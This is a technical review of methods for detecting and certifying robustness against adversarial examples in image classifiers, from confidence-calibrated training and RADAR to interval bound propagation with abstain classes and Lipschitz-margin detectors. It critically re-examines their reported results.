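The detector hₖ only needs to resist changes that also make the classifier answer k, but Yin and colleagues drop that condition and train it against all changes. The maximum over all changes is at least as large as the maximum over those that make the classifier answer k, so training that lowers the first also limits the second. The detector can therefore be trained without the classifier, and the inner step only has to fool the detector. However, each detector has to resist many changes that would never have fooled the classifier, and the builder has to train and attack a separate network for every class. Yin and colleagues call the amount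 of computation a major drawback, and on ImageNet they trained only one detector, for dogs.

They also built a version without a classifier. It outputs the class whose detector has the highest logit, and rejects the image if that logit is low.

On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8/255, the detectors for the first two classes had AUCs of 0.92 and 0.95 when attacked directly. Raising the attack from 40 steps to 500 lowered these by at most about half a point. An attacker needed an average L2 change of 1.5 to get past the system without a classifier when the threshold rejected 5% of clean images. Getting past the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner had found hardest to beat required a change of 1.1. But the system without a classifier made about as many errors under attack as the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which cannot reject inputs.

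Yin and colleagues overstate the method when they describe it as giving a performance guarantee. The inequality behind the guarantee holds for the true maximum, which projected gradient descent may not find.

Their attack on the complete system is also flawed because, once the classifier gives a wrong label, it raises the highest logit among the detectors for all the wrong classes, while the system checks only the detector for the class that the classifier chose. If the classifier answers "dog" while the truck detector has the highest logit, the attack keeps making the image look more like a truck, and the dog detector still rejects it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried attacks tailored to the defence, and asymmetrical training was reportedly one of them.

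The detectors are differentiable, but they are separate networks from the classifier and are trained separately. The version without a classifier is closer to an integrated detector because the same weights produce both the label and the rejection score, though those weights are spread over ten networks.

### Low confidence on attacked images

A classifier can also serve as its own detector. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) reject an image if the classifier's confidence, its highest class probability, is below a threshold. They train the network to give high confidence on clean images and low confidence on attacked ones. Chen and colleagues later criticised CCAT for rejecting images with harmless changes.

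The inner step maximises the probability of whichever wrong class is highest, because the threshold would reject a hesitant wrong answer.

The outer step trains the network towards a mixture of the correct label and a uniform guess over the K classes:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) / K, with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞ / ε)^ρ

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10. With ten classes, the target falls quickly as the change grows:

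| Size of the change, as a share of ε | λ | Target probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each training batch is half clean examples and half adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial training trains the classifier to make confident predictions right up to the perturbation bound, but adversarial examples often exist just beyond it. A uniform prediction, which gives every class equal probability, is expected to generalize to larger or unfamiliar perturbations better than a confident one.

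The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers among images that the attacker can get past the threshold. The threshold rejects at most 1% of correctly labelled clean images. Both networks can reject images, and both were trained only on L∞ attacks, with half of each batch clean.

| Data and training | L∞ attack, 0.03 | L2 attack, 2 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | 62.7 | 98.4 | 15.5 |
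| CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | 68.4 | 52.2 | 6.7 |
| House numbers, ordinary adversarial training | 56.0 | 99.4 | 2.5 |
| House numbers, confidence-calibrated | 39.1 | 29.0 | 2.1 |

The L2 figures for the calibrated networks are too low. These images have 3,072 values, and a change of 0.03 at every value has an L2 length of 0.03 × √3072 = 1.66. An L2 bound of 2 therefore allows every change that the L∞ attack can make, so a perfect L2 attack would do at least as much damage. But the measured error was lower under the L2 attacks than under the L∞ attacks, by 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on house numbers. The percentages leave out images that the system always rejects, but there are too few of those to explain the gap. The L2 attacks must have failed on many images where the L∞ attacks succeeded. Some of the apparent robustness to an unfamiliar norm therefore comes from a weak search,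 although the contrast with 98% and 99% is large enough that some of it may be real.

A later test weakened the L∞ result as well. Pang and colleagues attacked a confidence-calibrated CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and measured its accuracy on the inputs it accepted. Its accuracy was 51.7% under an ordinary 100-step attack but 34.2% under a multi-target attack, which runs separate searches towards different wrong classes. Two adversarially trained networks with other rejection rules stayed at about 55% accuracy, losing less than two points from the first attack to the second.

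Calibrated training has all three properties of an all-neural system. Confidence has a gradient, one loss trains both classification and detection, and the classifier's existing output serves as the detector, so detection adds no parameters.

### Two coupled rejection scores

A network can be confident in a wrong prediction, so its confidence doesn't reliably show which predictions are wrong. A better score would be the probability that the network gives to the true class, which Pang and colleagues call the true confidence. Nobody knows the true class when the system is in use, so they train a small extra network to estimate the true confidence.

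The classifier shares every layer except the last with an extra network, A, whose output is between 0 and 1. The rejection score, called the rectified confidence, is c · A(x), where c is the classifier's confidence in its prediction for image x. Suppose the classifier gives an attacked cat image 0.7 for dog and 0.2 for cat. Its confidence is 0.7, but its true confidence, the probability it gives the correct class, is 0.2, so the ideal value of A(x) is 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29. For a correctly classified image, the two confidences are equal, so the ideal value is 1.

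Training adds a term to the usual loss of adversarial training:

total loss = classification loss + λ · BCE( c · A(x), true confidence )

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, with the true confidence as the target. If A is 0.5 for the attacked cat, the score is 0.35 and this term is 0.55. The term reaches its minimum of 0.50 at the ideal A.

The classifier could reduce this term by moving the true confidence towards the score, which would defeat the purpose, so Pang and colleagues stop the gradient from passing through the true confidence. They also stop it from passing through c when the predicted label is correct, so that training doesn't concentrate on easy images. When the predicted label is wrong, the gradient still reaches the classifier through c and can lower its confidence in that label.

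The two scores support a small theorem. If c is above ½ and the label is right, the true confidence equals c and is also above ½. If the label is wrong, the true class gets at most 1 − c, which is below ½. An estimate of A that is off by at most ξ/2 still separates the two cases, provided that c is above 1/(2 − ξ):

- With a correct label, the score is at least c(1 − ξ/2), which is more than ½.
- With a wrong label, the score is at most (1 − c) + cξ/2 = 1 − c(1 − ξ/2), which is less than ½.

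For ξ = 0.2, the system would need a confidence above 0.56 and an error in A of at most 0.1. Pang and colleagues say that this prevents an attacker from producing a wrong label and a misleading score at once. The claim holds only where A is accurate enough, and checking that requires the true label. The theorem doesn't cover images on which A is badly wrong, and an attacker can look for those.

The measured gains are small. Under a ten-step attack, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 57.2% accuracy on accepted inputs when it rejected by confidence, and 58.4% when it rejected by the learned rectified score. Rejecting by the true confidence would have given 88.8%, so the rectified score achieved 1.2 points of a possible 31.6-point improvement.

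The results also depend heavily on the attack. Under AutoAttack, the network's accuracy was 48.6% without rejection and 84.3% with it. Under the multi-target attack, accuracy with rejection was only 56.2%. AutoAttack searches for inputs that change the label without taking the rejection score into account, so the network probably often gave these inputs low-confidence answers that were easy to reject.

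Pang and colleagues train against attacks on the classifier alone, though their method also allows training against attacks that target the score. They tested the system against attacks using five joint objectives, with 500 steps and ten starting points, and report that it still did better than rejection by confidence. In another test, fooling the classifier took an average L2 change of 0.87, and fooling both the classifier and the detector took 3.28. The second figure overstates the protection because the attack had to raise the score above the median for training images. A real attacker only has to pass the threshold, which 95% of correctly labelled images do.

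This system has all three all-neural properties too, although the stopped gradients limit how far the detector's loss can reshape the classifier.

### Training only the detector

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second complete network as the detector. The detector takes the image directly as input and has two outputs, "benign" and "adversarial". In the inner step of training, the method, RADAR, uses the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues against both networks, with perturbations bounded by 16/255. It then updates only the detector.

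The detectors had first learned to recognise ordinary attacks, against which their AUC was 1.00. Against the orthogonal attack, their average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.13. After 20 more epochs with that attack in the training data, this average rose to 0.98. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 1%.

The gain against this attack is real, but the result is too good to be an accurate measure of the system's overall robustness. With the ResNet-50 networks, the classifier mislabels 6.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the detector rejects 5% of clean images, and no attack succeeded. That implies a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 88% at 16/255. By Tramèr's theorem, this would require the existence of a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, but the best one on RobustBench has 75.3%. Lapid and colleagues tested only the orthogonal attack used in training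 and a close relative of it, so attacks unlike these two could well do better.

RADAR has only one of the three all-neural properties, the usable gradient. Lapid and colleagues chose this design to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that comes with training a robust classifier. Keeping the networks separate also let them reuse detectors, most of which had an AUC of at least 0.99 with classifiers they hadn't been trained with.

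| Method | What the training attack tries to fool | Usable gradient | Trained under one loss | One network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetrical training | one detector at a time | yes | no | no |
| Confidence-calibrated training | the classifier's label and confidence | yes | yes | yes |
| Coupled rejection | the classifier | yes | yes, with some gradients stopped | yes |
| RADAR | classifier and detector | yes | no | no |

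### Judging the 2026 verifier

The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far is the most recent of these systems, and its results are modest enough to be credible. Like RADAR's detector, it is a neural network separate from the classifier. RADAR's detector classifies an input as benign or adversarial, whereas the verifier g is trained to predict the true label of an attacked image. The system rejects an image if g assigns too little probability to the label chosen by the frozen classifier f.

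The inner step picks a wrong class r for each image and, in seven steps, minimises

CE(f(x′), r) − CE(g(x′), y) + 0.05 · G(x′, r)

where CE is the cross-entropy. The first term pulls the classifier towards r, and the second pulls the verifier away from the true label y. G is small when the classifier's activations resemble those of clean images in class r, a pattern that Vashagh and Razavi-Far call a signature. The outer step trains g to give y on both the clean and the attacked image, and to stay close to f's probabilities on the clean one.

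On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier's bypass rate is 57%, against 98% to 100% for four detectors based respectively on confidence, an energy computed from all the logits, distance to the class average, and activations weighted by logistic regression. None of the four was trained against an attack on itself. That training accounts for the verifier's whole advantage, since removing it in a separate comparison raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. The system was harder to fool without the signatures, with a bypass rate of 51%, although the verifier's clean accuracy was lower. The extra term may have diverted the training attack from its main objective.

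The 57% is a share of 1,000 attacked test images per run, 100 for each target class, averaged over three runs. The classifier labelled each image correctly before the attack, and the attack then made it give a wrong label chosen in advance. Excluding failed attacks makes little difference, because at least 96% of attacks produced the chosen label.

The bigger gap in the evaluation is that each image was attacked with only one target class. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can try all nine wrong classes and use any attempt that succeeds. With a 57% chance per attempt, at least one would succeed on 99.9% of images if the attempts were independent. Because some images are harder to disguise than others, the true rate lies somewhere between 57% and nearly 100%. Running an untargeted attack, or nine targeted ones per image, would measure the true rate.

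Robust accuracy with rejection is roughly 34% to 40%, before counting other targets. The classifier labels 93.4% of clean images correctly, and attacks succeed on 57% of those, which leaves 40%. False alarms affect 5.6% of clean images, which could lower the result to about 34%. This estimate passes the plausibility test because the best classifiers do far better, even at the full bound.

That also means the verifier gives less protection than an ordinary robust classifier. The ResNet-18 of Pang and colleagues, the same type of network as the verifier, classified 48.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack without rejecting any. The verifier does better on clean images. Its system correctly labels and accepts at least 88% of them, while adversarially trained networks of this type label about 83% correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to the verifier, which was trained on only half of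 the training images.

The verifier is 86% accurate and the classifier 93%, so they must label at least 7% of clean images differently, yet the system rejects fewer than 6%. It accepts some images even though the verifier gives another label a higher probability, because a stricter threshold would reject too many clean ones. An attacker therefore only has to raise the verifier's probability for the wrong label above the threshold, even if another label still scores higher.

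The 96% bypass rate under an L2 attack may be due to the loose L2 bound, 3.0, rather than a weakness to an unfamiliar norm. A change of 8/255 at every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.74, so the L2 attacker can make every change allowed to the L∞ attacker, and more. Results from other collections fit this explanation. House-number images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, and their bypass rate was 95%. STL-10 images are larger, at 96 by 96 pixels, so a change of 8/255 everywhere has an L2 length of 5.2. The same L2 bound is therefore relatively tight for STL-10, where 38% of L2 attacks got through, compared with 51% of L∞ attacks. Separating the effect of the norm from the effect of the bound's size would require a test on CIFAR-10 with an L2 bound well below 1.74.

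### How joint training goes wrong

Robust accuracy with rejection doesn't show whether a system rejects too much, so Chen and colleagues plot a curve. For each α between 0 and 1, the curve gives the share of images on which the system fails if it is allowed to reject only changes larger than αε. If the penalty for a rejection falls linearly from 1 for a clean image to 0 for a change at the bound ε, the total penalty is the average height of the curve.

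On MNIST with a bound of 0.4, the curve for the confidence-calibrated network rises from 24.5% to 99.3% by α = 0.05, which is an input change of 0.02. The curve cannot fall after that, so its average is at least 95%. The training target probably explains the jump. Stutz and colleagues trained on MNIST with a bound of 0.3, and for a change of 0.02 their formula sets the target probability of the true class at only 0.55. A smaller ρ would make the target fall more slowly.

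**Lost clean accuracy.** Stutz and colleagues illustrate why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy with two clean images that lie exactly ε apart and have different labels. Adversarial training applies each image's label at the other's position too, so the classifier can at best get the more common image right and the rarer one wrong. If the rarer image makes up 30% of the data, the error is 30%. With the calibrated target, the attacked copy is trained towards a uniform prediction, so the classifier can still predict the clean image's own label. On CIFAR-10, before any rejection, the error on clean images was 8.3% with normal training, 10.1% with calibrated training and 16.6% with ordinary adversarial training.

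If the classifier is frozen, adding a detector can reduce accuracy on clean images only through false alarms. Lapid and colleagues report the same clean accuracy with RADAR as without it, 92.4% for one network. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, counting rejected clean images as errors would lower that accuracy by up to five percentage points.

**Overfitting to the training attack.** Adversarially trained networks on MNIST had an error of 1.7% at the training perturbation bound of 0.3 and 100% at 0.4. Testing slightly beyond the training bound reveals this overfitting.

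Detectors can also miss changes smaller than those they trained on. RADAR's detectors, which trained at 16/255, generally did better against large changes than against small ones. Across the bounds tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the orthogonal attack succeeded up to 17% of the time. A larger bound still permits small changes, so the true success rate can't fall as the bound grows. The detectors therefore seem to have learned to recognize full-sized changes, and the attack at 16/255 didn't search for subtler ones.

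**Conflict between the losses.** In the inner step, the search for an adversarial image must fool both the classifier and the detector, and it can get stuck fooling only one of them. Yin and colleagues first attacked their system by turning the detectors' output into an extra logit, as Carlini and Wagner had done. The classifier's label kept switching between right and wrong while the detectors continued to reject the image. They solved this by working on one requirement at a time, as Bryniarski and colleagues later did. If the training images come from a search that stalls in this way, the detector is never trained on strong attacks.

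In the outer step, the classifier and detector conflict only if they share weights. Lapid and colleagues describe the classifier's training as competing with the detector's, but their classifier doesn't train, so in RADAR only the attacker faces a conflict. When weights are shared, the conflict shows up as one loss rising whenever the other falls. Pang and colleagues shifted the balance by sharpening the probabilities that the rejection score learns from. Moderate sharpening raised accuracy on accepted inputs under attack from 58.4% to 61.1% but lowered it on clean ones from 86.9% to 85.2%. Further sharpening reduced both accuracies.

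The outer step lowers the loss on the images that the search found. It can do this by making the system correct on the images around each clean image, or by masking gradients, which means changing the loss so that the search no longer finds the images the system gets wrong. The training loss doesn't show which has happened. Masking is more likely when the search is short or coarse. Yin and colleagues found that the step size Mądry and colleagues had used to train a robust classifier didn't produce robust detectors.

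One sign is that different searches break different images. On house numbers, the best single attack on the calibrated network produced an error of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image over 84 searches gave 39.1%. For the ordinary adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the calibrated network's larger gap as evidence that it is harder to attack. Attacking it does take more computation, but their training target also makes the network's output almost flat near the edge of the allowed region, where a search from a random start has little gradient to follow. The best single attack started from the unaltered image.

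After RADAR's training, the attacker's loss stopped improving within a few steps, at values orders of magnitude higher than before training. Lapid and colleagues read this as resilience, but the loss would also level off if the attack were stuck in a flat region of the loss surface. To check, an evaluator could take the images that fooled the system at a small bound and use them as starting points for the attack at 16/255. These images are already successful attacks within the larger bound, so the success rate at 16/255 can't be lower than at the small bound.

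## Proving that no attack within a bound succeeds

When an attack on a detector such as RADAR stops making progress, either no adversarial example exists within the bound or the search is stuck. A certificate can settle the question for a particular image x by proving that no x′ within ε of x makes the system give a wrong label. The proof covers every x′, so it holds whether the attacker follows gradients, uses a smooth stand-in for them, transfers images from another network or guesses. The designers of a certified detector therefore don't need to hide its gradient and can make it fully differentiable.

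Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. If an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 test images and 50 others have certificates, the true robust accuracy is between 50% and 60%. Researchers usually report the certified error, which is the share of test images without a certificate, or 50% in this example.

Finding the exact worst case is too slow for large networks. Practical methods instead compute a range that is sure to contain every possible output but may be wider than necessary. An image without a certificate may therefore still be safe.

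### Interval bound propagation

Gowal and colleagues introduced one of the cheapest of these methods, interval bound propagation (IBP), in 2018. It starts with a range for each pixel, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints m and half-widths h, the outputs before the ReLU have

midpoint = W·m + b,  half-width = |W|·h

where W holds the layer's weights, b its constants, and |W| is W without its minus signs. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

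In this example, the image has two pixels, x = (0.60, 0.50), and ε = 0.1, so the first pixel ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6. The layer has two neurons.

| Neuron | Midpoint | Half-width | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = x₁ + x₂ | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| v = x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |

These ranges are exact, but errors appear in the next layer. If a neuron there adds u and v, IBP adds the ends of their ranges and gets 0.9 to 1.6. The sum could reach 1.6 only if the second pixel were both 0.6, which maximizes u, and 0.4, which maximizes v. The true range is 1.0 to 1.4. IBP does not record which pixels produced each range, so the error tends to grow with every layer.

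A slower method called β-CROWN reduces this error by splitting the problem into cases. The neuron v is unstable, meaning its range before the ReLU includes both negative and positive values. If v is positive, the sum is 2x₁, which lies between 1.0 and 1.4. If v is negative or zero, the ReLU outputs zero and x₁ can't exceed x₂, so the sum lies between 1.0 and 1.2. Together the two cases give the true range. But N unstable neurons can require 2ᴺ cases, which is more than a million for N = 20. β-CROWN is therefore too slow for training large networks, whereas IBP needs only about two passes through the network per image.

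Once the ranges reach the last layer, an ordinary classifier has a certificate if the true class's logit is always higher than every other logit. The simplest test compares the lower end of the true logit's range with the upper end of each other logit's range. A tighter test first subtracts each other class's last-layer weights from the true class's, then computes the range of the difference between the two logits.

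### Certifying an abstain class

An abstain class makes the requirement easier to meet, because the system may also reject the altered image. With y for the true class and r for the abstain class, the condition for every wrong class k is

min over x′ within ε of max( Z_y(x′) − Z_k(x′), Z_r(x′) − Z_k(x′) ) ≥ 0

At every point in the region, either the true class or the abstain class must score at least as high as k. In the following example, the true class is cat.

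| Class | Logit for the clean image | Range within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.9 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Reject | 2.5 | 2.1 to 4.0 |

Within these ranges, the cat logit could fall to 1.0 and the dog logit could rise to 2.0, so dog might beat cat somewhere in the region. But the reject logit never falls below 2.1, so dog never has the highest logit. The system answers "cat" or "reject" for every image in the region, and it answers "cat" for the clean one.

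The condition can hold even when neither class beats the rival everywhere. Suppose cat leads dog by 0.2 + t and reject leads dog by 0.2 − t, where t depends on the image and ranges from −1 to 1. Cat trails dog by 0.8 at one end, and reject trails it by 0.8 at the other. But the average of the two leads is always 0.2, so at least one of them is always positive. In general, the verifier looks for a weight w between 0 and 1 for which

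w · (Z_y − Z_k) + (1 − w) · (Z_r − Z_k)

has a lower bound of at least zero. This expression is linear in the activations of the last hidden layer, so IBP can bound it directly.

The proof has to cover the classifier and the detector in the same calculation. An abstain class makes this simple because it only adds one row of weights to the last layer. A detector that uses nearest-neighbour search would need a separate kind of proof.

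### Training for the certificate

IBP gives useful results only if the network's ranges stay narrow, and an ordinary network's usually don't. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, therefore trained a classifier and its abstain class together for certification. Their loss has three parts:

total loss = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_natural

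- L_robust is the worst cross-entropy within ε when only the true label counts as correct.
- L_abstain is the worst value within ε of the smaller of two cross-entropies, one for the true label and one for "reject".
- L_natural is the cross-entropy on the clean image.

The two worst cases can't be computed exactly during training, so the loss uses upper bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP). Joint training without certificates instead estimates the worst-case loss with an attack, which underestimates it, so training can lower the estimate by making adversarial examples harder for the attack to find without removing them. Lowering the IBP loss avoids this problem because the true worst-case loss can't exceed it.

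*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) compares this system with two certified classifiers that can't reject. IBP-CROWN combines IBP with tighter, linear bounds. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images.

| Method | Clean error, 8/255 | Certified error, 8/255 | Clean error, 16/255 | Certified error, 16/255 |
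|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 50.51 | 68.44 | 68.97 | 78.12 |
| IBP-CROWN | 54.02 | 66.94 | 66.06 | 76.80 |
| One abstain class | 55.60 | 63.63 | 66.37 | 67.92 |

Compared with IBP, the abstain class lowered the certified error by about 5 points at 8/255 and 10 points at 16/255. It raised the clean error by 5 points at 8/255 but lowered it by nearly 3 at 16/255. Its certified error of 67.92% at 16/255 is close to the certified errors of the two ordinary classifiers at half that bound, as Tramèr's theorem would suggest.

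On MNIST with a bound of 0.4, Baharlouei and colleagues report results against a 100-step attack, which gives only a lower limit on the worst-case error. The attack succeeded on 6.68% of images with IBP and 4.15% with one abstain class, but the clean error was higher with the abstain class, at 4.74% compared with 2.27%.

The attack's success rate is lower than the clean error because rejecting a clean image counts as a clean error but not as a successful attack. The certified error can also leave out such images, since the abstain condition can hold for an image that the system rejects even when clean. Robust accuracy with rejection counts an image as correct only if the system accepts its clean version, so for MNIST it can't exceed 95.26%, whatever the attack results.

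### Several abstain classes

A single abstain class can be too simple to cover every kind of adversarial example. Baharlouei and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line. A third of the points are clean and lie around 0, and the rest are adversarial and lie around −10 and 10. A network with no hidden layer and one abstain class can only reject everything on one side of a threshold, so it misses half the adversarial points and has an error of about 34%. A second abstain class can reject the points on the other side, which reduces the error to below 1%.

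Another layer could merge several abstain classes into one, or draw the more complicated boundary, but it would loosen the IBP ranges. In a small test with 400 points, IBP failed to certify 13 for a network with two abstain classes and 21 for an equivalent network with one more layer and a single abstain class. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore keep the extra classes in the last layer. The certificate requires that the true class or one of the abstain classes always scores at least as high as each wrong class.

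Training may leave some of the new classes unused. In the example with points on a line, both abstain classes can end up rejecting the right side. Moving one of them slightly doesn't reduce the error, so gradient descent doesn't move it to the left side. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy. On CIFAR-10, a small network improved as they raised the number of abstain classes from one to four, but with ten it did worse than with one.

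Their remedy uses the weights from the certificate. With several abstain classes, the verifier assigns a weight to the true class and to each abstain class, and the weights add up to 1. Training adds the penalty

μ · Σₘ max(0, threshold − average weight of class m)²

where the average covers a batch of images and all their wrong classes, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. A class that contributes little to the certificates raises the penalty, so training has to find a use for it. With this penalty, a network with ten abstain classes did about as well as the best one without it. The designer can then simply use as many abstain classes as ordinary ones, without searching for the best number.

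On a deeper CIFAR-10 network, the extra abstain classes lowered the certified error from 63.63% to 61.45% at 8/255 and from 67.92% to 64.57% at 16/255, and the clean error changed by about a point or less. Baharlouei and colleagues also checked the networks with extra classes using β-CROWN, which gave certified errors of 57.55% and 62.81%. Their claim of an improvement of more than 5% on CIFAR-10 fits the β-CROWN figures, but part of that gain comes from the better verifier, because they checked the network with one abstain class only with IBP in this comparison. With IBP used for both, the gain is 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 at 16/255.

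At 16/255, the certified error (62.81%) is lower than the clean error (66.25%). A clean image that the system mislabels can't have a certificate, because the region a certificate covers includes the clean image itself. So at least 3.4% of clean images must count as certified even though the system rejects them. Robust accuracy with rejection can't exceed 33.75% at this bound, although the certified error suggests it could reach 37%.

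In a separate test at 8/255, projected gradient descent succeeded on 60.29% of images, more than the 57.55% that β-CROWN left without a certificate. An attack can't break a certified image, so the two tests must have used different networks or counted errors differently. The clean errors also differ slightly (56.44% and 56.72%), which suggests different networks. If so, results vary by almost 3 points between networks, more than the gain from the extra abstain classes at that bound.

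### A detector based on the classifier's margin

All these systems require a network trained for certification. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two properties of an existing classifier. The first is the margin q(x), the gap between its two highest logits. The second is the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output can change, so moving the image by a distance d moves the logit vector by at most L·d.

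Suppose a clean image x has the label cat, and an attacker moves it to x̂, at most ε away in L2, where the label is dog. Cat led dog by at least q(x), and dog now leads cat by at least q(x̂), so the gap between the two logits has changed by at least q(x) + q(x̂). Moving the logits by Lε can change the gap between two of them by at most √2·Lε, because one can rise while the other falls. Therefore

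q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x)

The defender doesn't know x, but q(x) is never negative. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of up to √2·L·ε is therefore certified to reject every adversarial example within the bound, whatever attack produced it.

This version of the detector requires a known value of L. For an ordinary network, the provable values are too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues tested it on SortNet, a network designed to have L = 1. On CIFAR-10, the detector rejected 10.5% of clean images at an L2 bound of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each colour value by only about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

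Zhang and colleagues compare this with an older rule, which rejects every input whose certified radius, q/(√2·L), is less than ε. They report that the older rule rejected 59.0% of clean images at ε = 0.3 and 86% at ε = 0.5. But the two rules are the same inequality rearranged, so the difference in their rejection rates must come from the constants or the way the radii were calculated. The new rule's rate at ε = 0.5 is almost the same as the older rule's at ε = 0.3, as if one test had used a lower threshold than the other. If the higher threshold is correct, the lower one doesn't give a valid certificate.

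The detector also rejects more than robust accuracy with rejection requires. A clean image with a margin above √2·L·ε has no adversarial example within ε, so the detector accepts only images that were already safe without it. A threshold half as high would let the detector add something. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the full threshold is 0.71 and half of it is 0.35:

- A clean image with a margin of 0.4 passes the lower threshold. An attack on it can reach a margin of at most 0.31, so the detector rejects every adversarial example.
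- A clean image with a margin of 0.1 fails the lower threshold. An attack on it could reach 0.61 and get through, but the detector already rejects the clean image, which counts as an error anyway.

At ε = 0.5, halving the threshold lowers the false-positive rate from 58.5% to somewhere between 10.5% and 31.5%, the same rate that the full threshold gives at ε = 0.25. Zhang and colleagues' stricter threshold makes sense if the attacker can choose the starting image, for example to get a forbidden picture past a content filter, because such an attacker would pick an image that is already ambiguous.

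### The version for pre-trained classifiers

For ordinary classifiers, Zhang and colleagues estimate L from the input itself. Given an input z, the defender runs ten steps of an attack within ε, stopping if the label changes, and calls the result z′. The simpler of their two detectors uses

L′ = ( q(z) − q(z′) ) / ( √2 · max(‖z − z′‖, ε) )

and rejects z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε. Here q(z′) is the lead that z's own label still has at z′, so it is negative if another class has overtaken it.

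The search never goes further than ε, so the maximum in the test's formula is always ε, and √2·L′·ε equals q(z) − q(z′). The condition then simplifies to q(z′) ≤ 0, which does not contain the Lipschitz constant. The detector therefore rejects an input exactly when the defender's own attack changes its label. This is the rule that Chen and colleagues used, except that the search radius is the full bound instead of about a sixth of it.

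The more elaborate detector also moves the input uphill to a nearby point with a large margin, called the local centroid, and compares distances. It too rejects whenever the defender's attack changes the label, and it may reject some other inputs. It gave the following results, in percent, on 500 ImageNet images against an attacker unaware of the detector.

| L2 bound | ResNet-50, attacks rejected | ResNet-50, clean images rejected | ViT-B/16, attacks rejected | ViT-B/16, clean images rejected |
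|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.7 | 9.4 | 100.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 99.6 | 23.7 | 99.0 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 99.3 | 32.8 | 99.0 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 | 99.8 | 53.5 | 99.3 | 26.6 |

The detector catches nearly every attack because every adversarial example lies within ε of its clean original, which the classifier labels differently. With an ordinary classifier, it also rejects many clean images, because they usually have adversarial examples nearby. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it rejected 93.6% of clean images at a bound of 0.5. Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack and lowered the rate to 32.2%. For an L∞ bound of only 2/255, the detector rejected 90.5% of clean images.

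Zhang and colleagues describe 64% to 80% of the successful ResNet-50 attacks as formally certified, meaning that L′ is large enough for the inequality to hold between the adversarial example and its clean original. This isn't a certificate in the usual sense, because the check requires the original and covers only the attacks they tried. The share fell to between 12% and 33% on ImageNet when they maximised the margin of the wrong label to get past the detector. Taking the largest of several estimates of L′ raised it to between 93% and 96%, but made the detector slower and increased false alarms.

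The detector did well against the stronger attack, which fooled both it and the classifier on at most 0.9% of ImageNet images. But that attack wasn't designed to make the defender's search fail. An attacker could look for an adversarial example where the gradient is nearly flat or points the wrong way, so that ten steps don't find the other label. Without a valid L, nothing rules this out, so the earlier worry about weak searches also applies to the defender's search.

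### What a certificate costs

The certified CIFAR-10 networks lose most of their accuracy on clean images. At 8/255, the network with several abstain classes fails to label 56.7% of clean images correctly, while the leading RobustBench model at that bound mislabels 6.4%. The RobustBench model also keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack, compared with at most 42.45% robust accuracy with rejection for the certified network. The comparison is uneven, because a better attack would lower the RobustBench figure but not the certified one. The certified network is also small, with four convolutional layers and two other layers.

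Loose bounds account for only part of the lost accuracy. For the classifier trained with IBP, projected gradient descent succeeded on 65.23% of images and the certified error was 68.44%, so a perfect verifier could certify at most 3.2 percentage points more of the images. Training accounts for more of the loss. To keep the ranges narrow, the network has to respond weakly to changes in its input, which also makes it less able to tell similar classes apart.

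Training also takes a lot of computation. Baharlouei and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 3,200 passes through the data on four graphics processors, raising ε slowly from zero. They note that even the fastest methods, such as IBP, were limited to MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they expect that datasets with many classes may need many more abstain classes.

A certificate also applies to only one norm and one bound, although it implies a weaker guarantee for other norms. On CIFAR-10, an L2 certificate of 0.5 also covers every L∞ change up to about 2.3/255. An L∞ certificate of 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to 0.031, because an L2 attacker could put the whole change into a single pixel value. Neither certificate covers a small rotation of the image, which can change many pixel values by large amounts.

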